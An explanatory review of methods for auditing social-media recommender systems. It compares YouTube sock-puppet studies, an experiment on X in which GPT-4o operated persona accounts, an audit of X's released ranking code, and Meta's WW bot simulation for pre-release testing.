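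The audits also used different viewing histories. Haroon's puppets watched 100 political videos of one leaning in a row, while real histories mix politics with other subjects. Hosseinmardi and colleagues object that the earlier audit assumed a far higher concentration of extreme content than any real user consumes. They also found that YouTube matched recommendations to an account's history differently when the account was signed out, as Haroon's puppets were. These are good reasons not to apply the 65.5% figure to actual Republicans, but they don't make it wrong as a description of how YouTube responded to the puppets.

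The teams also measured different things. Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured average partisanship, which can fall even if one video in 50 comes from a conspiracy channel. Their result is therefore compatible with Haroon's finding that a third of puppets encountered at least one problematic channel.

Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, had already suggested how audits using bots that always follow recommendations could give different results from records of real viewing. (Horta Ribeiro and West also worked on the counterfactual bots.) The three researchers built a toy recommender with 600 simulated users and 600 items in five political categories. It used collaborative filtering, scoring an item for a user by whether people with similar histories had consumed it.

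When new users picked at random from what the toy system offered, they drifted towards the extremes. For those who started with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When users instead picked what suited them, they consumed less extreme material than they would have by choosing from the whole catalogue without a recommender. Extreme items appealed to few people, so most users passed over them, which made the system less likely to offer them. The researchers compare the model to an existence proof. It shows that one recommender can produce both kinds of finding, but not that YouTube works this way.

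A little notation separates what an account *can* be shown from what users *typically* are shown. For some kind of video, let *r*(*h*) be its share of the recommendations that an account with history *h* receives, and let *π*(*h*) be the fraction of users who have that history. Then

typical exposure = Σ *π*(*h*) × *r*(*h*)

with the sum running over all histories. A scripted audit measures *r*(*h*) for the histories its authors picked, which establishes possible exposure. It says nothing about *π*(*h*). Real viewing records such as Nielsen's supply that part, at least for the people and devices in the panel, which left out mobile phones.

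### The objection that test accounts are not people

Companies have long objected that scripted accounts are unrealistic. In 2024 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, reported that YouTube had recommended sexualised gaming videos, misogyny and material about self-harm to accounts posing as teenagers. A YouTube spokesperson quoted by KIRO 7 answered that it was hard to draw conclusions from test accounts, which "may not be consistent with the behavior of real people". In *Congratulations YouTube Now Show Your Work*, Mozilla complains that the company responded to one critical story after another by attacking the researchers' methods.

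Some evidence supports the objection. In a study of vaccine videos described by the University of Illinois, real users saw slightly more pro-vaccine content as they moved from one recommendation to the next, while automated queries and browsers with no history drifted towards irrelevant videos. Unrealistic accounts can therefore understate an effect as well as exaggerate it.

Scripted accounts may also lack inputs that their designers overlooked. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) had puppets read news articles on other websites, many of which carry Google's trackers. In preliminary results from 100 puppets, YouTube's recommendations to those using Chrome then moved slightly closer to known false claims, by 0.0134 on a text-similarity scale. There was no such rise for puppets using Brave, a browser that blocks trackers. The effect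 is tiny and may not replicate. If it does, most scripted accounts have lacked some of the information YouTube has about real users.

Auditors reply that a test can be useful without being typical, because it can show what the system is able to serve. Alexandra Johnson of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, argued similarly about eating-disorder videos recommended to an account posing as a 13-year-old girl. Citinewsroom's *YouTube still recommending eating disorder videos to teens, research finds* (2026) quotes her as saying that "one video is too many", particularly for vulnerable users.

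This reply is strong where a company has promised, or the law requires, that something should not happen to a certain kind of user. Suppose one user in 1,000 has a viewing history that leads to 10% of their recommendations being harmful videos, while the share for everyone else is 0.1%. Average exposure is then only about 0.11%, but on a service with 2.6 billion users, the heavily exposed group is 2.6 million people. A scripted account with that history would detect their exposure, which the average would hide.

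The recommender's response to a test history doesn't show how many people see harmful videos or how the recommender affects society. Interpreting that response also requires assuming that somebody could plausibly have the history. A 13-year-old could easily watch ten diet videos in a row, but it is hard to imagine anyone watching 100 political clips for exactly 30 seconds each. Auditors can make test histories more realistic by replaying real ones. They can also have language models operate the accounts, which researchers have tried on X.

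### What audits from 2025 and 2026 add

A recently published audit can rely on old data. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* appeared in November 2026, but its bots collected recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign. In UC Davis' *How Automated YouTube Recommendations Foster Polarization*, Haroon calls the algorithm "a moving target" and describes keeping a few puppet accounts running to track its changes.

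The newest evidence on rabbit holes is reassuring but limited. For ISD's *Men, algorithms and how YouTube shapes media consumption* (2026), analysts set up three accounts posing as American men of about 30, one interested in cryptocurrency, one in Minecraft and one in male stand-up comedians. They used each account to watch and like at least 150 videos on its topic, then played them all three more times. A browser tool recorded the homepage every 15 minutes for two weeks. Roughly half to two-thirds of the recommendations matched the account's interest. News and politics made up 3% to 8%, with no visible ideological bias, and ISD found no significant amount of extremist or harmful content.

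ISD's alarming reports of 2022 and 2024 used different inputs, so this result isn't evidence of improvement since then. The 2022 accounts had watched right-wing figures, and the 2024 accounts had posed as teenagers. The new test's tool also only recorded recommendations, so it can't show where following them would lead. ISD says that no controlled study can replicate authentic behaviour.

Other recent audits show that non-political viewing can affect which political videos an account receives. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, ran 160 accounts that each made a fifth of their clicks on news and politics. Half the accounts spent the rest on cars, sports and gaming, and half on how-to, style and personal video blogs. The two groups received political videos that differed in issues, ideology and the politicians involved. The researchers call the groups "male-coded"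 and "female-coded", but the accounts differed only in what they watched. The result therefore concerns viewing habits that are more common among men or women, not how YouTube treats users it has classified as men or women.

On Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief vertical videos, recommendations may drift away from politics. *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) cites findings that short-video services move quickly from controversial starting points to apolitical or visually neutral clips. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) collected 50 recommendations from each of more than 4,000 starting videos to measure such drift, with viewing times of 3 seconds, 15 seconds and the full length. YouTube has a separate recommender for short videos, so neither of the older audits would have detected any such drift.

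Bots can't be used to measure how recommendations affect people, so researchers have also run experiments with human participants. The University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* describes four experiments in which about 9,000 participants used an imitation of YouTube with either slanted or balanced recommendations. The recommendations had little effect on their political beliefs. Participants chose their own videos, which addresses the criticism that scripted bots don't choose as people do, but the experiments covered only short-term exposure.

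*Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) tested a fear among parents in Kyrgyzstan that YouTube was steering their children from Kyrgyz towards Russian. Team members had earlier observed how children there found videos, and the audit's scripts used the same routes, search and recommendations. Assistants labelled the languages in 10,741 videos. Accounts that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons were likely to see fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than accounts with no history, contrary to the assumption that YouTube simply gives people more of what they watch.

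CCDH's eating-disorder test comes closest to a repeated measurement. In Britain, its account watched ten videos about dieting and body image, and the group classified about one in four of the next 100 recommendations as harmful in 2024 and one in ten in 2026. MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026) gives the group's headline figures as one in three and one in nine, from a test that covered the US, Britain and the EU.

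The drop is probably real, though with only ten starting videos, one or two unusual ones could shift the British figure. CCDH credits Britain's legal duty to protect under-18s from such videos, which came into force in July 2025, between the two tests, and the enforcement of the European Union's Digital Services Act. But according to Citinewsroom, the American accounts produced similar results, and neither law applies there. YouTube may have made one change worldwide, or the supply of such videos may have shrunk for other reasons. Google removed the videos featured in the report, so the supply has changed since the test.

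## X tested with simulated users and read through its released code

In November 2024, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University studied X's recommender by running hundreds of test accounts on the live service and having a language model decide how each one reacted to posts. In 2026, two researchers at the University of St. Gallen published an audit of recommender code that X had since released.

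The test accounts got more toxic and more right-leaning posts from X's algorithm than from the accounts they followed, but the part of the system responsible could not be identified from their feeds. The code contains several possible causes, but few of the numbers needed to choose between them. The two studies also describe different versions of X, and X has replaced both.

### Accounts run by a language model

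Morosini, Cen and colleagues report the experiment in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They wrote 14 personas, taking age, gender, race, city and education from population statistics. They based the personas' politics on work by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation that sorts Americans into nine political groups. Eight personas leaned left and six right. One persona was a white man in Alabama, aged 50 to 64, with some college education and "Progressive Left" views.

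For each post an account saw, software sent GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, a prompt containing the account's persona and the post's text, author and counts of likes, reposts and replies. GPT-4o then chose to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore the post. It had no memory of earlier posts. The prompt required a choice other than ignoring at least once every five posts, so that X would have some engagement to learn from.

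Before the experiment, GPT-4o also picked accounts to follow from X's suggestions. From election day on 5 November until 28 November, each test account was due to browse eight times a day for about ten minutes. Half the sessions used the For You feed, and half used the Following feed, which shows posts by followed accounts in reverse chronological order.

The experiment ran 826 accounts, half of them for 12 days or less. The paper's abstract gives the planned number, 1,120, but an appendix explains that many accounts failed X's verification. The abstract also reports over 200,000 exposures, where an exposure is one post shown to one account. This is still a large sock-puppet audit, but a typical account had about half the planned time to build up an interaction history.

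The accounts were less predictable than scripted ones, but their behaviour was not obviously more human. GPT-4o opened the replies to 57% of posts, whereas few people read the replies to most of the posts they see. It liked 6% of posts and followed only 13 authors in the whole experiment.

### Changing one signal and keeping the persona

The team planned 80 accounts for each persona, in four groups of 20. One group gave X the persona's own details, and each of the other three changed one detail. For the Alabama progressive, one group connected through internet addresses in Illinois, another gave birth dates that made the user 18 to 29, and a third used women's names. GPT-4o received the original prompt in every group, so it kept reacting as an older man from Alabama regardless of the details given to X.

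The quantity of interest is

Δ(*s*₁, *s*₀) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*₁, *π*] − E[*Y* | *S* = *s*₀, *π*]

*S* is the detail X can see, such as the age implied by the birth date, and *s*₀ and *s*₁ are two values of it. *Y* is an outcome, such as the share of toxic posts, and E[ ] is its average. The policy *π* is the rule that turns a post into a reaction, in this case GPT-4o with one persona's prompt. Because *π* is the same in both groups and the team assigned accounts to them at random, any difference larger than chance would produce comes from X's response to the detail.

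Comparing real users of different ages mixes X's response to their birth dates with differences in their behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 9% of the posts older users see are toxic, against 5% for younger users. If an account that behaves like a younger user but gives an older user's birth date sees 6%, X's response to the birth date accounts for one point of the four-point gap, and the other three come from what older users do on X.

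The design fixes the rule for reacting, but the reactions depend on what X shows. If X shows the supposedly younger accounts more basketball, GPT-4o will react to basketball, and X will learn from those reactions. Δ therefore includes the effect of any feedback loop that builds up over the weeks. This makes it closer to what a user would experience than the effect of a birth date on a single ranking.

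GPT-4o's odd behaviour cancels out only if it shifts the results for both groups by the same amount. If X takes age into account mainly for accounts that open a lot of replies, the result will hold for those accounts but not for people who just scroll.

X also doesn't ask new users for their gender or location. The team assumed X could infer both from display names and IP addresses, which is plausible, but nobody outside X can check. If changing a test account's display name has no effect on its recommendations, X may ignore gender or may never have inferred it.

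### What the For You feed added

To measure amplification, Morosini and colleagues compared the share of some kind of post in each account's two feeds:

amplification = (share in For You ÷ share in Following − 1) × 100%

Software labelled the posts, counting a post as polarising if it set social or political groups against each other in moral terms. An asterisk below marks a result whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

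| Kind of post | Share of the Following feed | Amplification, all personas | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| By authors with many followers | 64.5% | +3.4%* | −11.0% | +38.4% |

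The amplification percentages are relative, so they look bigger than the change in a feed. Toxic posts rose from 3.9% of posts to about 5.4%, or roughly one extra toxic post in every 65. Political posts rose from 38% to about 43%, a larger change in what a user sees.

Right-leaning posts gained about as much among left-leaning personas as among right-leaning ones. If X were simply showing people posts they agreed with, the gains would differ. The team interprets this result as a general tilt in what the algorithm distributes. Toxic posts, by contrast, increased only among left-leaning personas.

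However, only For You includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the ratio reflects both how X finds posts and how it ranks them. A right-leaning tilt could arise at either stage.

The Following feed is not a neutral baseline either, because X suggested the accounts in it. It had more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones, although most of the personas leaned left. Republicans had just won the election and may have been posting more, but X may also have suggested more right-leaning accounts. If it did, the For You figures understate how far X as a whole tilted these users' feeds.

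GPT-4o's tendency to open replies might explain some of the toxic posts. If a progressive persona sees a post insulting progressives and opens the replies to see how people answered, X may treat that as interest and show it more insults. The left-leaning personas would then have received toxic posts partly because of how GPT-4o behaves when it plays a progressive. Morosini and colleagues accept that GPT-4o's biases could affect the level of amplification in this way.

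The effective sample is also smaller than 826. Accounts with the same persona behave alike, so the team sensibly calculated its confidence intervals by resampling personas. But there are only eight personas on the left and six on the right, and intervals based on so few groups are often too narrow. The gap of 84 percentage points in toxic posts would still be clear with much wider intervals, but the smaller differences between left and right may not be.

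### Demographic effects that disappeared in the average

For age, gender and location, the team used a simpler outcome, which was the share of each kind of post in For You minus its share in Following. It first averaged the effects over all personas, which gave 18 tests, one for each combination of the three details and six kinds of post.

Two results were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one. Showing an older age increased the extra share of toxic posts in For You by 0.8 percentage points, and showing a more urban location reduced the extra share of polarising posts by 1.6 points. Neither result remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Gender had no significant effects.

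The team then estimated the effects separately for each persona, which gave 14 × 3 × 6 = 252 estimates. Of these, 26 were significant at the 5% level, roughly twice the 13 or so expected by chance. For each of the six kinds of post, a joint test rejected the hypothesis that every effect was zero. The team concludes that X responds to demographic details, but in different directions for different people. If a woman's name raises the share of left-leaning posts by two points for one persona and lowers it by two for another, the average effect is zero even though the name changed what both users saw.

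This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The 826 accounts average about 15 per group, and the three estimates for each persona use the same baseline group. If that group got an unusual set of feeds, all three estimates would shift together, so a run of "significant" results is more likely than it would be with independent tests. The team calls the analysis exploratory and relies on the joint tests rather than individual estimates.

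The experiment also appears to include an accidental placebo. One persona's original and changed locations were both in California, and the team chose internet addresses only by state, so X should have seen no difference. Any gap between those two groups would be a useful noise baseline for the other 13 personas.

Even if none of the persona effects replicate, an average effect of zero does not show that a recommender treats all groups alike. To detect differences between groups, an auditor has to plan for enough accounts in each one.

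### Following the code backwards from the timeline

The feeds did not show where the tilt arose, and published code seems the obvious place to look. X first released parts of its recommender in March 2023. Its owner, Elon Musk, said at the time that outsiders would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what the service would probably show users. Bekavac and Mayer tested how far that held for the version X published in September 2025.

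That version has about 615,000 lines of code across dozens of services, so reading all of it was impractical. They listed the components that X had publicly described as active or new, then worked backwards from the code that assembles the finished timeline to check that the feed used each one. From there they traced every piece of information back to its source, or as far as the published code went. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help trace references between files and checked each claim against the code themselves.

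They sorted what they found into four tiers of inspectability:

| Tier | What a reader of the code can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The rule that removes posts older than 48 hours |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X runs it with | The factor that lowers the score of posts by strangers, 0.75 by default |
| III. Interface only | That the software asks another service for a result, but not how that service works | Grok's labels for posts |
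| IV. Opaque | A name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra chances of retrieval |

A paying subscriber's reply must pass through several steps to reach a user who doesn't follow that subscriber. About 35 sources of strangers' posts might retrieve it, but which of them run depends on unpublished settings (tier II), and some query outside indexes (tier III). The age limit is visible in the code (tier I). The software then fetches the author's subscription status and, if X has turned Grok on, Grok's labels (tier III). An external model predicts how the user will react (tier III), and unpublished weights turn its predictions into a score (tier II). Someone reading the code can therefore follow these steps but can't calculate whether the user will see the reply.

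### Thirteen dead ends

Bekavac and Mayer use "dead end" for a point where running code depends on something that X did not release. They found 13:

| Subject | What is missing | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Two ranking models, called Navi and Phoenix; the service that matches users' interests to posts; the settings and data behind authors' reputation scores | 4 |
| Settings | The values of the 30 ranking weights; the switches for Grok, Phoenix, the evergreen channels and logging | 2 |
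| Grok | The model and prompts that produce its labels; the definitions of the labels; the key to its topic numbers | 3 |
| Selected content | The source of the evergreen table; the way X fills its index of evergreen videos; the product behind the video carousel | 3 |
| Accounts | The process that assigns gold, grey and legacy verification badges | 1 |

Ten of the 13 are in tiers III and IV. Bekavac and Mayer conclude that the components that decide which posts appear, and in what order, fall into those two tiers. That is slightly too strong, since the ranking weights are in tier II and can reverse the order of two posts by themselves. But this makes little practical difference to a reader who has neither the weights nor the model.

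X's use of Grok makes its filters harder to understand from the code. The safety code X published in 2023 included classifiers, programs that sort posts into categories, and readers could see how X had built and trained one of them. In the 2025 code, some filters rely on Grok instead, and the code doesn't define any of Grok's labels, such as "spam" and "slop". Readers also can't tell from the code whether Grok was active, because the relevant switches are off by default and X sets the real values elsewhere.

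Releasing Grok would not fully solve this. X's software labels each post once and stores the label, but a language model may give a different label if run again. To explain why a post disappeared in March, an auditor would need the label X stored at the time.

One Grok label marks posts as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label "does not affect the recommendations", and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict this. However, the software can count how many posts with each label it has served and log the counts with the viewer's user ID. This function is also off by default. If X has turned it on, the company has almost exactly the same figures for its real users as Morosini and colleagues estimated using 826 simulated users.

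### Code that no longer runs

A published file may not be part of the running system. The 2025 update rebuilt the For You feed around a new pipeline, or sequence of steps, but left three older pipelines in the release. Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 references in that old code to settings that the 2025 release doesn't define, all of which were defined in the July 2023 version.

These look just like dead ends. They include 17 ranking weights and filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links. A reader who searched the 2025 release for the word "competitor" could easily claim that X was suppressing its rivals and hiding the settings, even though nothing in the new feed calls that code. Bekavac and Mayer write that they would have made similar mistakes if they had not checked which code the feed could reach.

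The code X released in March 2023 multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Those multipliers were gone by 2025, but the ranking model still uses the author's subscription status as one of many inputs, and it may raise a post's score, lower it or have no effect.

Even a visible multiplier is hard to interpret. An analysis of the 2023 code, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, warns that a score two to four times higher does not necessarily mean two to four times the reach. If a post needs a score of 0.30 to enter a user's feed, multiplying by 4 gets a post in by raising its score from 0.10 to 0.40, but a post raised from 0.05 to 0.20 still falls short. Only X could have known how the multiplier affected reach, because it can compare groups of users with and without it.

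### Which version of X each study describes

The experiment and the code audit came out within months of each other in 2026, so it is tempting to use one to explain the other. The dates argue against it:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | The test accounts browse X |
| December 2024 | Musk announces a major overhaul of the recommender |
| September 2025 | X publishes the code with the Grok labels |
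| January 2026 | X publishes a rewritten recommender |
| July 2026 | Date of Morosini and colleagues' paper |
| August 2026 | X publishes ranking weights and more of its filters |
| October 2026 | Musk announces two more changes to ranking |
| November 2026 | Bekavac and Mayer publish their audit |

The December overhaul came three weeks after the last test session. According to Musk, it gave one of the models ten times as many parameters and used three times the computing power for training. X therefore probably stopped using the trained model behind the results in the amplification table before the end of 2024. We also can't assume that the Grok labels in the 2025 code affected those results, since X publicly announced that change later.

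X has also replaced the system whose code Bekavac and Mayer read. Its engineers announced the rewritten version on 20 January 2026. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the new version uses an architecture taken from the language model Grok-1, and Musk promised a new release every four weeks. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse it because they had already started their analysis and X's help pages still pointed to the older code.

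In August, X released much more of its code. Antipov (2026), in the Russian report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), describes a release with working ranking weights, filters and code for Phoenix. Phoenix was switched off by default in the 2025 code. X told reporters that the published code was 10 to 15 times larger than before, according to Global Dating Insights' *X Opens More of Its Ranking Algorithm Code to The Public*.

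The release includes one of the things Bekavac and Mayer asked for, the production weights, but only for the 2026 system. Nobody can use them to work out what the 2025 code did, let alone to explain feeds from 2024. The weights do show that copying a link is one of the strongest signals in the 2026 system. No test account ever copied one, because GPT-4o could only like, follow, read replies or ignore. If X valued link-copying as highly in 2024, the experiment did not test one of the system's strongest signals.

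X also introduced a tool called "Under the Hood", which gives users a file on how the ranking system has affected their account and posts. Pensler notes in *Auf GitHub* that it works only for people who have posted at least ten times in the past month. The test accounts never posted, to avoid affecting real users, so a repeat of the experiment could use the tool only if its accounts posted. Pensler also reports that parts of the scoring and ranking system can run outside X, which might help researchers build simulations.

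Outsiders still have to trust that the published code is the code X runs. *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Musk promised in July 2026 to publish everything and to invite outside reviewers to confirm the match. Hutchinson is sceptical because Musk had also promised regular updates to the 2023 code, which received two substantial updates in two and a half years. On 20 October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two further changes, meant to make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies. At least some of the weights from August may therefore already be out of date.

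In November 2024, Morosini and colleagues found that new accounts with these personas got more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts from For You than from Following. Of these results, the right-leaning one is the strongest evidence about X today, because other studies found a similar tilt in other versions of the feed. Twitter's own experiment found one in most of the countries it covered, before Musk bought the company. Bekavac and Mayer also cite a separate sock-puppet audit of the 2024 election in which the default feeds of new accounts leaned right. A tilt that has lasted through a change of owner and several models is more likely to appear in the next model than one seen only once. But none of these studies tested the feed that X rebuilt around Grok's architecture.

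The code audit is still useful mainly as a method and a list of questions. Anybody can apply the method to the 2026 release by starting at the timeline and tracing the code backwards. A regulator can use the 13 dead ends to decide what to ask for, but should first check which of them remain in the new system.

### How much access auditors need

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs white-box and outside-the-box access as well as black-box access. For X, they are right about identifying causes, because the feeds that Morosini and colleagues recorded could each be explained by the models that find posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, the ranking weights, paid verification or a glut of right-leaning posts after the election.

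Casper and colleagues are less convincing if "insufficient" applies to every question. Test accounts were enough to establish whether For You contained more toxic posts than Following, without any access to the code. The code was insufficient too, since Bekavac and Mayer could not report how any mechanism affected what users saw. But this is only a weak argument against Casper and colleagues, because they have full access in mind and X withheld the trained models and most of the settings.

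The two kinds of access are most useful in sequence. After learning from the code that a viewer's own subscription can affect the ranking settings, an auditor can buy subscriptions for half the accounts that share a persona and compare the feeds. This experiment needs only black-box access, but few people would think of running it without having read the code.

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who founded an algorithm-auditing company, thinks that testing a system on real historical data is enough for many audits. For instance, an auditor can run past applications through a lending program and compare approval rates across groups without reading the code.

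For X, the equivalent would be records of which posts it served to which users. With those, an auditor could measure the political tilt of real feeds without having to account for GPT-4o's odd choices of what to read. The logging function in the 2025 code suggests that X could produce such records fairly easily, although the auditor would have to check Grok's political labels first. O'Neil's view holds up well for questions about how much of something people see, and these records would be better evidence on those questions than anything test accounts can offer.

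O'Neil's approach works less well for the question about age, gender and location. Records might show that older users get more toxic posts, but older users also behave differently, and only an experiment like the one with the personas can separate the effect of age from the effect of behaviour. Old records also contain no reactions to posts that X never showed, so they are a poor guide to what a new ranking would do. The approach makes the code less necessary, but outsiders don't have the records, so an auditor of X would still need the company's cooperation or a legal order.

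Cen and Alur compare black-box audits to crash tests, and the comparison closely fits the X experiment, which Sarah Cen helped lead. Morosini and colleagues argue that the patterns auditors look for often emerge from what a system optimises and can't be found by reading its source code. Nobody could have predicted the 80% increase in toxic posts for left-leaning personas by reading X's 615,000 lines of code.

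A crash test stays informative for years because the factory keeps making the same car, but X changed its recommender within weeks of the experiment. Testers would have to repeat the experiment after every major change, and users would already be using the new version by the time the results were ready. Morosini and colleagues suggest that companies could run such simulated users in a separate test environment before releasing a change, so that the results would at least apply to the version users were about to get.

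## Facebook's simulation on its own code, and simulations built by researchers

Facebook has already built something like the pre-release test environment that the X experimenters proposed. In 2020 its engineers described a community of bots that befriend and message one another through the company's own software, isolated from real users. The company, now called Meta, later used the simulation to find crashes and to test whether reported posts come down when they should.

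The published results are good evidence that Facebook's simulation finds software faults, but they don't show that a bot's feed resembles a person's. Researchers outside the companies have to build their own recommenders, which is a serious handicap. However, some have compared simulated users with records of real ones, and the simulated users soon diverged from the people they represented.

### Bots that run on Facebook's own code

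In *WES*, Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020) use the term "web-enabled simulation" (WES) for a simulation that runs on a service's real software. Facebook's version is called WW, to suggest a smaller World Wide Web. It runs on the hundreds of millions of lines of code behind Facebook itself and models only the users, whereas most simulations start with a model of the service.

A run begins with a script that creates the bots and their surroundings, such as a set of groups containing fake news. The software then advances a virtual clock, lets the next bot act, records what happened and repeats until it reaches a set goal. Some bots act at random and some follow rules. Others use reinforcement learning, trying actions and increasingly choosing those that earn a reward. A friend request from one bot to another passes through the same systems on Facebook's servers as a real one. In the 2020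 version, though, the bots called Facebook's internal software directly instead of using the app or website.

The bots are test accounts, and privacy rules keep them away from real users. A layer called the mechanism controls what each bot can see and do. A bot that only reads could in principle look at real data, but one that posts or sends messages needs an artificial network of friends. Facebook's software also has to recognise bots so that the company's statistics about real people exclude bot activity.

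The mechanism lets engineers test a change without rewriting Facebook. In one use, a scammer bot earns rewards for finding suitable victims, and other bots follow rules to act like likely victims. The software then searches for versions of the mechanism that make the scammer's job harder. Ahlgren and colleagues point out that a good version might hide likely victims from scammers without having to identify a scammer.

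They distinguish "platform realism" (how far a simulation uses the real service) from "end user realism" (how closely the bots behave like people). WW has high platform realism by design, and many tests need little end user realism. On Facebook Messenger, bots that regularly messaged each other were enough to reveal faults that reduced the number of messages sent, and their conversations didn't need to be realistic. Recommenders are harder to test this way because what they show depends on what their users like.

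### Finding faults before release

Facebook (2020) described WW as "research-only" when it announced the project that July, and gave the example of bots trying to buy guns or drugs. By 2022 Meta was using WW in routine testing. In *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations*, Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues (2024) describe a "Test Universe" that runs on WW and contains only test accounts and synthetic content. By August 2023 it had 82,177 test users, and about 21,000 employees had taken one over to try features by hand.

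Each test user has a persona that sets how often it posts, comments and so on. Every day the test users interact and the software generates new content, so each account builds up an interaction history. To measure how much this history helps testing, Alshahwan and colleagues had Meta's automated testing tool, Sapienz, explore ten pre-release versions of the company's apps using accounts with simulated histories and, separately, blank accounts. The accounts with histories revealed 560 distinct crashes, 115% more than the 260 revealed by the blank accounts.

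Facebook for Android accounted for 266 of the 300 extra crashes, and in the other four apps the increase was between 21% and 29%. Across the ten versions, the blank accounts found no crashes that the others missed, but they did reach some code that the others didn't, such as the screens that welcome new users. This may matter to auditors who open new accounts for every test, since software can treat new users differently for reasons unrelated to what the auditor is studying.

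WW's current status is unclear. The August 2023 figures are the latest detailed public information about it. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (January 2026) cites the earlier work on WW, but that doesn't prove the system still runs.

### Checking the simulation against the live service

A digital twin is a simulation that exchanges information with the thing it copies, which may be a physical object such as a jet engine. *Facebook's Cyber-Cyber and Cyber-Physical Digital Twins* (Ahlgren, Bojarczuk et al., 2021) discusses the less familiar case in which one piece of software simulates another and each affects how the other behaves. Another 2021 Facebook paper, *Measurement challenges for cyber cyber digital twins*, applies the term to the WW simulation and treats checking its results as an open research problem.

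Simulations of user behaviour are hard to test because nobody knows the correct result in advance. If engineers could predict what a community of users would do, they wouldn't need to simulate it. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking whether two results are related as expected. For example, adding scammers to a simulation should not reduce the number of scam messages, whatever the correct number is. *Testing Web Enabled Simulation at Scale Using Metamorphic Testing* (Harman, Ahlgren and colleagues, 2021) reports a suite of more than 40 such tests for WW. About half the tests gave inconsistent results when the simulation ran online, and none did in its offline mode. Tests like these can catch a simulation that contradicts itself, but passing them doesn't show that it behaves like the real service.

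Tuli, Bojarczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference*, came closer to comparing the simulation with reality. They built a tool that takes the expected result of each test from records of what happened on the live service. In one test, a bot posts a live video and another bot reports it for "unauthorized sales". Facebook's software creates a review job, and a third bot, playing the human reviewer, answers "delete". The test passes if the software then deletes the video, as it did when real people took the same steps.

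The tool produced 2,464 candidate tests from 3 million log entries. These tests passed 31% of the time on average. Meta kept only those that had run more than 50 times and passed more than 95% of those runs. That left 39 tests, with an average pass rate of 99.84%.

The 99.84% is weak evidence of how faithfully WW reproduces Facebook, because Meta had discarded the tests on which the two disagreed. The 31% is too harsh a measure, since the tool deliberately picked some odd cases and had bugs of its own. Filtering out the disagreements made sense for Meta's purpose, because engineers want tests that rarely raise false alarms. The tests did expose bugs in the moderation software, some serious enough to need long investigations.

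All of these tests concern what happens to a post after somebody reports it, and none compare WW's feeds with real ones. That would need a different experiment, in which a bot copies a consenting user's history and engineers measure how much the bot's feed overlaps with the user's. Meta is well placed to run such an experiment.

### Six ways a copy can differ from the live service

An auditor or regulator testing a recommender in a copy like WW would need to know how the copy's feeds might differ from live ones. Meta's papers document several differences in the set-up. The effects on a feed, listed in the right-hand column, are inferred from how recommenders work.

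| Difference | What Meta's papers document | Likely effect on a feed (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial users | Bots act at random, by rules, by training or by persona | The system personalises using weak or misleading signs of taste |
| Fewer items | WW is a scaled-down community; about 82,000 test users supply the Test Universe | Posts suit each user less well, and rare subjects may be absent |
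| No current content | The Test Universe's content is synthetic, though some of it is new every day | News, trends and sudden surges of interest are missing |
| Missing data from other users | Test users interact only with each other | Popularity, and the tastes of "people like you", reflect bots |
| No retraining | Nothing about whether ranking models learn from bots | The feedback loop reaches an account's history but not the next model |
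| Different experimental settings | Facebook's software can tell bots from users, and the mechanism can change what bots see | Bots may get a version of the feed that few people get |

A simulated copy of a service can hide a danger if it has too few items. Suppose one video in 10,000 is about self-harm. A service with 10 million videos has about 1,000 of them, enough to fill a vulnerable teenager's feed for days. A copy with 1,000 videos picked at random probably has none, so the recommender would pass a test there that it might fail on the live service. A small copy can also suggest a danger that the live service doesn't have. If a copy of X had only 1,500 posts, fewer than the roughly 1,700 candidates that X's 2025 software gathered, every post could reach the ranking stage, including some that never would on the live service.

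Meta adds new posts to the Test Universe every day, partly because features such as Facebook Stories expire, but these posts don't reflect current events. A frozen copy made from real data contains posts about events that were current when they were written, but the posts become outdated.

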